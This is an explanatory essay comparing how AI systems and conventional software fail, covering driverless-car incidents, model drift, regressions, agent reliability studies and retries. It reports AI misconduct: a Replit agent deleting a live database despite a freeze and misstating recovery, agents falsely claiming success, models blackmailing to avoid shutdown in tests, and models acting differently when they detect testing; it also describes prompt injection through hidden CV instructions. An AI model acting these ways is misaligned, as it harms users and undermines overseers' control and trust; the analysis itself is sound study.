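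Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests for a person to check a crossing, but how safe the change is depends on how often those checks used to prevent a mistake.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The cars in San Francisco stopped and waited for help, but on freeways Waymo's cars drove into areas closed for construction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in April and May 2026 the software several times failed to recognise closed ramps and work zones in Arizona and California. One passenger said the car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights.

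Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides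 on freeways after ban in California*).

The department's statements describe what the cars did but not the technical cause, so distribution shift is only a plausible explanation. Waymo's cars must have encountered roadworks before, but crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles differently at every site, and a car may encounter a combination unlike any in its training data.

Waymo's overall safety record is weak evidence about this problem. Potter reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But a car drives few of its miles in work zones, so it could handle them badly without much effect on that average.

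The remedies differ more than the triggers do. Once engineers understood the British flight-plan failure, they could filter out every plan with the same four conditions. Waymo changed its software after the spring incidents, but similar ones followed in November. The department now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones before it lifts the ban. By the same rule as for the 15 million flight plans, a car would have to handle about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo would need to repeat much of that testing after any change to the driving model that might affect how the cars handle roadworks.

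## Do models age and resist repair as legacy code does?

Roads keep changing while a driverless car is in service, and each change to the car's software may break something that used to work. Owners of older software have faced similar problems for decades. In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas argued that software can become useless or unmanageable without any decay in its text. He accepted the obvious objection that a program is a piece of mathematics, so one that is correct today will still be correct in 100 years, but he thought it was beside the point.

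### Two ways a program ages

A program ages if its owners don't update it as the world changes. Parnas finished his first software product in 1960 and believed it would still work perfectly if someone could find a Bendix computer from that time to run it on. But nobody would want it, because users had come to expect menus and instant replies.

A program also ages when people who don't understand its design change it. The design usually follows a simple idea, and newcomers add code that breaks its rules. The next engineer then has to learn both the rules and the exceptions, often from outdated documents. After enough of these changes, nobody understands the program. Parnas noted that even in the industry's early years, observers had documented systems in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average.

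Suppose a program has 100 errors and each fix introduces *r* new ones on average. Clearing them all takes 100/(1 − *r*) fixes, which is 200 if *r* is 0.5 and 1,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the engineers never finish. Parnas wrote that owners in this position often had to abandon the product or stop repairing it. He had heard of products with more than 2,000 known errors awaiting repair.

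The software researcher Meir Lehman had described both kinds of ageing as laws. According to Neamtiu (2011), the laws date from the early 1970s, when Belady and Lehman studied how IBM's OS/360 operating system had changed. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013) gives the first two in their 1974 form. The law of continuing change holds that people keep changing a system in use until replacing it becomes cheaper. The law of increasing entropy holds that the system becomes more disordered unless people work to prevent it.

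Lehman later reworded both laws. The 1996 version of the second, in a set of notes called *Laws of Software Evolution*, refers to complexity instead of entropy but keeps the condition: a program's complexity increases as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Under the 1996 version of the first law, a program in real-world use becomes less and less satisfactory unless its owners keep adapting it.

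### A fixed model and moving data

A model's parameters also stay the same until somebody retrains it, while the data it receives may drift from the data it learned from. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on four standard types of model, from a simple linear model to a small neural network. They used 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, waiting times at hospital clinics, flight delays at American airports and share prices.

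They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they chose a random date, trained a model on the previous year's data and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training. A ratio of 1 means the error hasn't changed since training. A ratio of 2 means the model's typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, has grown by 41%.

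Accuracy declined as the model aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others declined abruptly after performing well for a long time. On one weather dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then rapidly got worse, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the median error hardly changed while the worst errors grew, so an operator who watched only the median would have missed the problem.

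Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data can set off this ageing but cannot fully explain it. The weather example supports part of that conclusion, since both models had the same data and only one failed. But a fixed model's average error can change only if the mix of inputs and correct answers changes, so something in the data must have changed. Vela and colleagues avoided datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly, but the way that quantity depends on the inputs could still have changed slowly.

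Seasons can cause such a change. Errors in predicting flight delays and clinic waits rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even though the original data showed no obvious yearly pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data made errors that were more strongly seasonal and peaked higher than those of one trained on a full year. Training on many years would cover more conditions, but it would also teach the model relationships that no longer hold.

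Parnas's old program and these models both became less useful because they stayed the same while the world changed. The program would still give correct answers that people no longer wanted, whereas the models gave worse answers to the question they were built for. A payroll program with last year's tax rate is a closer match to the models, but it is easier to repair because the government announces the new rate and a programmer can find the old one in the code. Nobody announces a change in the relationship between an airport's schedule and its delays, and no single parameter in the model contains that relationship.

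These were small models that each predicted one number. A language model can avoid some of this ageing because the harness can put current documents into its prompt. If the prompt includes a refund policy that changed last week, the model doesn't need to have learned the policy in training. It may still rely on outdated training data, for example by writing code for an old version of a library.

### Changing anything changes everything

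Technical debt is the extra work that comes later from having built something quickly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued from experience at Google that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and some of their own. The main extra problem is entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which applies to a model's inputs, its training settings and the choice of training data.

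Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two thermometers that are equally accurate and make independent errors. The best estimate gives each a weight of 0.5. If the first thermometer's typical error doubles, the best weights become 0.2 and 0.8, because each weight should be proportional to one divided by the square of the typical error. Retraining therefore changes the second thermometer's weight, even though that thermometer hasn't changed.

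Entanglement can also spread between systems. Suppose one model always predicts deliveries ten minutes too early, and a second model, which tells customers when to be at home, has learned to add ten minutes. If the first team corrects its model, the second model's times will be ten minutes too late, although both teams did their jobs properly. Sculley and colleagues warn about such silent corrections. The danger is greater if the first team doesn't know that anyone else uses its predictions.

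Engineers can add models to correct the errors of earlier ones. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade, and it can reach a point where improving any one model makes the whole system worse. Legacy programs build up similar layers when programmers add exceptions to existing exceptions.

Conventional software has entanglement too. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system. But conventional software also has a well-tested way to limit the problem. Parnas recommended information hiding, in which programmers confine each decision that is likely to change to a small part of the code. If that decision later changes, engineers need to alter only that part. Programmers could do this, though Parnas complained that few did.

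Sculley and colleagues think such boundaries are hard to enforce around a model because its desired behaviour has no exact specification. Tools can trace which programs call a function, but in 2015 few could trace which models depended on a particular column of data. One remedy was to remove each input in turn, measure the effect, and drop those that contributed almost nothing, because even an unnecessary input could break the model if it later disappeared.

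### How far a repair reaches

When the rail company's programmer changes "over 65" to "65 or over", the fare changes only for 65-year-olds. Patches often have unintended effects, as Parnas's figures on new errors suggest, and at Anthropic, removing one workaround exposed a deeper compiler bug. But an engineer can usually find out which inputs reach the altered line.

Training a model to correct its output on one input can also change its output on others. Suppose a simple model decides whether an email is a complaint by adding up a weight for each word. It scores "late refund" too low, so a training step raises the score by 1, adding 0.5 to the weight of both words. This also raises the score of every other message that contains "late", so "Sorry I'm late" now scores 0.5 higher.

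Larger models behave in a similar way for small training steps. Let *g*(*x*) be the list of how strongly the score for input *x* responds to each parameter. If a training step adds *c* × *g*(*x*) to the parameters, the score for another input *z* changes by approximately

*c* × (*g*(*x*) · *g*(*z*))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In the email example, *c* is 0.5 and the two messages share one word, which gives 0.5. The repair leaves *z* alone only if this sum is close to zero. In a network with billions of parameters, nobody can check that for every input customers might send.

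A new line in a system prompt can affect just as much, since the model reads it with every request. For instance, Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies also lowered the tool's coding scores.

A new model can score higher on average than the old one and still fail on questions the old one got right. If the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 930, the replacement may have corrected 75 old mistakes and made 45 new ones, which makes the product worse for a customer whose work resembles those 45 questions.

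Comparing the two models once would not give a reliable count of these regressions, because a model that samples its answers can answer the same question differently each time. If it has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 9% chance that it will be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The operator therefore has to run each model several times on each question to separate the effect of the update from this variation.

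OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two ways to look for regressions in its models' behavior. The company runs fixed sets of tests on successive models, and it has different models continue real conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. But these tests can go out of date in a way that testing the fare program with an age of 65 cannot. Newer models may detect that a task is simulated when older models did not, and may then behave differently because they are being tested.

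Users sometimes report that a newer model is worse for their purposes. In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had gone backwards on many forms of usefulness. This is one experienced user's impression and isn't based on a count of tasks.

### Repairs that are too narrow

Training can also change too little of a model's behaviour. A model trained on examples of good behaviour may behave well only in situations that resemble those examples, whereas a programmer who corrects the fare rule corrects it for every 65-year-old.

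Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with tests that put Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models failed these tests largely because their safety training had consisted mostly of chat conversations, while the tests had them act on their own with tools. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests:

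| Examples used in the extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

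Thousands of examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, but examples that included the reasons had much more. The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model in them faced no dilemma itself.

The models differed more in a separate automated audit, where training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training towards a test can leave the fault in place and make it harder to detect. A crude version of this in software is making a failing test pass by writing its expected answer into the code.

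The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each reply in the advice conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. A maintenance programmer can also get a patch wrong, but can read it to see what it does. The poor examples showed acceptable behaviour too, and how little they helped became clear only after a model was trained on them and tested.

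The effect of a repair also depends on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Owners of legacy software have a similar problem when they apply one patch to several diverged versions of a program, but they can compare the versions line by line.

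In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies how models work internally, now spends more of its effort on tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour, a task that debuggers make routine for conventional code.

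There is also evidence that repairs can generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattering users. An agent could try a method in about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not targeted, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

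These faults were unusually favourable cases because they were well understood and already had public tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen in advance, so accepted methods may have done harm that nobody measured. The experiment is good evidence that a repair can generalise widely enough to fix a fault, but much weaker evidence that it leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged.

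### Depending on somebody else's model

A company that rents a language model doesn't decide when the model changes. Sculley and colleagues describe the same danger for a model that takes its inputs from another team's system. That team may update the system at any time, and even an improvement can cause harm. They suggest keeping a frozen copy until someone has checked the new version. Many vendors do something similar, keeping dated versions of a model available for a while. A customer who uses a dated version avoids sudden changes, but the model ages and the vendor eventually withdraws it.

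Withdrawal of a hosted model is more abrupt than the end of support for an old platform. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but computers running it still worked the next day. They became gradually riskier as new security holes went unrepaired, and many owners of legacy systems accept that risk for years. A customer of a hosted model has no copy to run, so once the vendor switches the model off, every request for it fails unless the vendor redirects it to a newer model. Redirected requests may then produce regressions without an error.

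ChatGPT users had little control over which model they used when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many complained that they preferred the old model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but a business can't count on a vendor to bring back a model it has withdrawn.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are more like ordinary legacy software. A company can keep one running as long as it has suitable hardware, but may eventually face the problem Parnas described, of having a working program and no machine to run it on.

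### Is a model easier to renew?

Old programs are often expensive to replace because they contain rules that nobody wrote down anywhere else. Parnas warned that restructuring a neglected family of programs might take several years, while customers kept asking for changes. Yet people can recover legacy code by reading it. Parnas once asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine, suggested some changes, and got the program working again.

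A model offers no such route, but its owner may not need one. If the training data and program still exist, the owner can train a new model on recent data without anyone understanding the old one. This is an advantage over legacy code. Where data change quickly, retraining can be routine.

Vela and colleagues write that automatic retraining requires a signal that the model needs it, a reliable training process, and a constant supply of recent correct answers. The correct answers can be the hardest to get. An airline learns within hours whether a flight was late, but a company may have to pay people to judge whether its chatbot's answers were correct. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones, and results can vary with the random seed. Vela and colleagues report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided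 automatic retraining for such reasons.

The cheaper a model is to test, the more often it makes sense to renew it. Suppose each renewal costs *K*, including tests, and errors due to ageing cost *a* × *t* per day when the model is *t* days old. If the owner renews every *T* days, the average daily cost is *K*/*T* + *aT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*K*/*a*). If *K* is $2,000 and *a* is $10, the best interval is 20 days. If cheaper testing reduces *K* to $500, the best interval falls to 10 days. The formula assumes steady ageing, so a schedule based on it would not protect an owner whose model suddenly failed after a good year, as the neural network did on the weather data.

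Replacing a rented language model can be as simple as changing a name in a settings file, but the surrounding software makes it harder. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature machine-learning system might be at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages and tends to tie the system to those packages' quirks. They advised putting a common interface around each package so that engineers could switch packages more easily. Such an interface can standardise the format of requests to a language model, but prompts and output checks may still depend on how the old model tended to respond.

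Coding agents may narrow the gap between models and legacy code by making old programs cheaper to rewrite. A company would still have to find out which quirks of the old program its customers rely on, and it has much the same task when it replaces a model.

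## Do AI systems also fail on ordinary inputs at ordinary load?

An AI service can get a routine question wrong even when its models are up to date, its inputs are short and it has plenty of spare capacity. Older software has relatively few failures of this kind, so the claim that AI systems fail the way older software does leaves them out.

If a payroll program miscalculates a typical salary, somebody usually notices within a month and a programmer corrects the rule. The correction then holds for every similar salary. After years of testing and use, most of the remaining faults appear only on rare inputs or under heavy load, which is partly why older software tends to fail in those conditions. But this process works only if a program that handles an input correctly once will handle it correctly again.

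### What a passed test proves

A conventional program given the same starting state and input normally produces the same result. Race conditions and defective processor cores can make results vary, and engineers treat them as faults to remove. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically.

Random sampling and batch-dependent arithmetic can change a language model's answer to the same prompt, so a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, it will probably pass a single test of that question but still give a wrong answer to about one in ten customers who ask it.

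Average scores hide this problem. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both average 80%, but the first would complete 80% of the tasks five times in a row, and the second only about 33%. An operator can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second can fail on any task.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

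### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and reading files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking.

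The study divides reliability into four dimensions, which come from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Test | Range across 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task five times and compare outcomes, actions and costs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Reword requests, change data formats and make tools fail | 0.84–0.99 |
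| Predictability | Ask the model how confident it is, then compare with the result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Look for broken rules and rate the harm | 0.77–1.00 |

A task's outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. This equals 1 if all five attempts end the same way, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. The most accurate model solved 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.85 for outcome consistency. It would get that score if one attempt differed on nearly a quarter of its tasks and all five agreed on the rest. Consistent failure also raises the score, so the least accurate model scored 0.80 despite solving 16.7% of tasks.

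Rewording requests lowered the models' accuracy more than technical faults did. When requests contained typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing, the models kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Most models lost almost no accuracy when tools failed, but this test was mild. In the published procedure, the test software retries failed calls, so only about 2% of calls end in a fault that the model has to handle.

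Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their average success rate, but it may not show which answers are wrong. The most accurate model gave higher confidence to a success than to a failure only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On safety, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score, which excludes safety, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The score is hard to compare directly with the rise in accuracy because robustness was already close to its maximum for most models.

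About three quarters of the gap between the lowest and highest overall scores comes from predictability, which partly measures accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are correct. The consistency scores are better evidence for the conclusion. They vary little between models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones.

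The results also depend on the task. GPT-5.5's consistency score on Princeton's *Agent* page is 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other. Each benchmark used only one harness, and another might have produced different results. The final version corrects an earlier version's formula, which gave every task with mixed outcomes a consistency of zero, and fixes loopholes that let agents find some of GAIA's answers.

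### The newest models

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. It took the first of five runs as the official result and checked whether the other four agreed. The five models had 180 passes in total, and in 68 of those cases the model failed the same task in at least one other run. For Claude Fable 5.1, this happened with 21 of 43 passes.

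Some results suggest that newer models are more stable. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 passes, 11 were unstable, compared with 11 of 37 for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more stable than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but less stable on a second benchmark of professional tasks. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

Measurements of instability also vary between series of runs. On the professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one series. In a second series with the same settings, they varied on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87.

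Two runs can also have the same average but succeed on different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Some tasks are much less stable than others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

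This variation makes it hard to choose between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28–44% of the time. The models ran on hosted services that could have changed between runs, so the variation may not come entirely from the agents, but customers would see the same variation.

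### A hundred steps at 99%

A small chance of error matters more when a task has many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a task without an error falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance falls to 50% after 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

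The formula applies to any series system, meaning one that works only if every part works. If each of 100 lights wired in series has a 99% chance of surviving the winter, the string has a 37% chance of lighting up in spring. But if a conventional program's rule is right for the first of 100 typical inputs, it will almost certainly be right for the rest, so the program does not face 100 separate risks.

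Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the steps are independent and the model never corrects itself. They tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost always right on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

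Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, later answers became less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Errors can also cluster in a way that raises the average completion rate. Suppose half of all runs have no risk of error and the other half have a 2% risk at each step. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of completing 100 steps is about 57%, because the errors fall in fewer runs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also argues that the simple formula is a poor guide when a model's errors depend on one another.

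Recovering from mistakes changes the result even more. A coding agent can run its program, see an error and correct the code. If it fixes nine in ten mistakes before they do any harm, the effective risk falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. But the agent can recover only if something reveals the mistake, such as a failed test. A wrong number that looks plausible may go unnoticed. *LEAD* (2026) argues that models need to break long tasks into parts to remain stable.

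### Invented answers without an exception

When a conventional program looks up a customer who isn't in the database, the search returns nothing, and the program can raise an exception to signal that it can't continue normally.

A language model on its own can always generate a next token, even when it lacks the necessary fact. If a user asks for a booking reference that appears nowhere in the prompt, the model may produce six characters in the right format. The software running the model raises no exception because the calculation worked as designed.

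Low probabilities are an unreliable warning of errors. They can be a sign of guessing, since a model with no information about a digit might give each of the ten possibilities about 10%. But a true sentence can also begin in many ways, each with a low probability, so an alarm for low probabilities would often go off on good answers. It would also miss a common misconception that the model repeats with high probability.

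Developers can train models to say "I don't know", but testing may discourage it. According to a 2025 post on Princeton's site for agent evaluation, OpenAI says models keep inventing answers because evaluations reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

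AI agents can also make false claims about their own work. On 97 of the professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues confirmed false claims of success in 17 runs by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. More than half of Sonnet's were overstatements that weren't tied to a specific defect. The researchers stress that their checks show a report was false, not that the agent knew it was. A conventional script can also report success after failing, but usually because somebody forgot to check for an error.

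An Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot a routine question about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot said that customers could claim the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, as Rabanser and colleagues recount. An outdated web page could have misled the customer in the same way, and the tribunal held the airline responsible for information from either source. But an employee can correct a web page and know what the next visitor will read.

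### Instructions hidden in data

Attackers deliberately cause some failures with inputs that look normal. Websites use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases, to find a customer's record. A badly written site inserts a visitor's text directly into the command. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database may carry it out.

Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text only as a value to search for, whatever it contains.

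Prompt injection looks like another failure that can occur on ordinary inputs at ordinary load. For example, a recruiter's AI system might receive an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. If the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the CV in its text, the model may follow it, even when the CV has a normal length and format and the system is under light load.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary and predicts the next token from all the text in its prompt. Developers can mark text such as a CV as data or train the model to give their instructions priority, but these measures only make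 an attack less likely to succeed.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. The practical advice is to have conventional code limit what the model can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to tools that those strangers aren't allowed to use.

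SQL injection and prompt injection have much the same trigger, an outsider's text that contains instructions. They differ most in the remedy. If a filter stops 99% of prompt injections and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection through any text passed as a parameter.

David C's conclusion is a judgement about current designs, and researchers may yet find a way to build a firm boundary into a model. SQL injection also remained common for years because many websites did not use the available protections. But a developer who assumes prompt injection already has an equally complete fix may give a model unsafe permissions.

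### The deleted Replit database

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted a live database, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant that the agent was not supposed to change anything. The deletion violated that instruction, but the agent still had the permissions to carry it out.

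The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. Many news reports repeated this explanation, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation for its actions whether or not it is true.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", in a post quoted by NDTV. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes.

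A faulty script is comparable to an AI system in some respects. If a programmer writes a script to clear a test database but gives it the address of the live one, it will delete the live data just as thoroughly. The same permissions allow the damage in both cases, and the most dependable remedies are also the same. Separate databases and working backups protect the company even if nobody knows why the deletion happened.

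The comparison is weaker for predicting the damage. A reviewer can find the script's command to delete data before anyone runs it, and a trial run on a copy of the data would show what it does. Nobody had to write the agent's command in advance, and the agent could complete the same job safely many times and then choose a different command.

The repairs also differ. A programmer can correct the address in the script and check that it points to the test database. Repeating "do not delete anything" in an agent's prompt may reduce the risk, but the operator would have to test how often the agent obeys. By the rule used for the flight plans, 300 trials without a deletion would show with 95% confidence only that the deletion rate is below about 1% under the conditions tested. Removing the agent's permission to delete live data would protect the database even if the agent ignored the instruction.

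## Do retries and backup systems work as well for AI?

An operator who cannot prevent a failure can often hide it from customers by running the request again or sending it to a spare system. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) explains why this works so well for conventional software. Gray worked at Tandem, a company that built computers to keep running when parts failed.

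### Faults that vanish on a second try

Gray distinguished two kinds of software fault. A Bohrbug, such as the rail company's "over 65" rule, causes a failure every time the program runs on the same input. A Heisenbug, such as the ticket program's race condition, tends to vanish when the program tries again or an engineer looks for it.

Bohrbugs are easy to reproduce, so testing and years of use remove most of them. Gray argued that the faults left in a mature program mostly depend on rare conditions, such as a brief device fault, a full disk or two operations that happen to overlap. These conditions have usually passed by the time the program runs again.

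To test this, Gray read the error logs of the spooler, a program that manages printing, on several dozen Tandem systems. When one spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. The retry failed for only one of 132 faults. This result comes from one well-tested program and covers only faults that the program's own checks had caught. Gray also cited a study of the MVS operating system, in which about 90% of software faults had a recovery routine and the routines succeeded 76% of the time, so the system recovered from about two thirds of the faults.

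Tandem's retries depended on two other features. Each part of a program checked its inputs and results and stopped as soon as it found an error. The system also undid any unfinished changes to the database, so the second attempt started from a clean state.

Running two identical copies in step would not have had the same effect, because both would have carried out the same faulty instruction, much as the identical backups did in Ariane 5 and the British flight-plan system.

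### Two attempts at a 10% failure rate

When a language model gives a wrong answer because of random sampling, a second attempt may correct it. When the cause is a misconception from training or a document missing from the prompt, every attempt may fail.

Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong. If attempts were independent, two in a row would both be wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But suppose half of the wrong answers come from 5% of questions that the model always gets wrong. The other half are spread over the remaining 95% of questions, where the error rate is 5/95, or about 5.3%. The chance that both attempts fail is then

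0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%. A third attempt lowers this only to about 5.0%, whereas with independence it would fall to 0.1%.

If a model fails a particular question with probability *p*, two attempts both fail with probability *p*². Averaged over all questions, this equals the square of the average *p* plus the variance of *p*. A retry therefore helps less when some questions are much harder for the model than others.

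Retries can help some agents much more than others. The GPT-5 agent in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* failed about 22% of its tasks on all ten attempts, so retries didn't help with those tasks. The *AgentLens* agent had only one scenario that it failed on every attempt, so retries could have fixed most of its failures if there had been a way to identify the successful runs.

When a failure persists, changing the conditions of the request can help. A system that always picks the top-scoring token will usually repeat its first answer, so retrying the same prompt is rarely useful. If a model gets a refund question wrong because it has no copy of the refund policy, giving it the policy will probably help more than any number of retries.

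### Knowing when to try again

The spooler retried because a process had stopped. An AI service gives an equally clear signal when it returns an error code or output in an invalid format, but not when it returns a fluent wrong answer. When there is a clear signal, a retry is much the same remedy as in older software, though it can also prolong an overload.

Suppose a model answers 10% of requests wrongly, and a check catches 60% of those wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Wrong answers to 4% of requests then reach the customer, and the other 6% of requests are retried. If attempts are independent, a tenth of the retries also fail, so 4.6% of all requests end in failure, compared with 1% if the check caught every wrong answer. If half of the wrong answers come from questions the model always gets wrong, the total is about 7.2%. Without a check, the system has no reason to retry,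 and the failure rate stays at 10%.

Agents can often check their programming work well by running tests. For a question about a refund, an operator might ask the model twice and compare the answers. This can expose an occasional error, but if the error is systematic, the model may give the same wrong answer both times.

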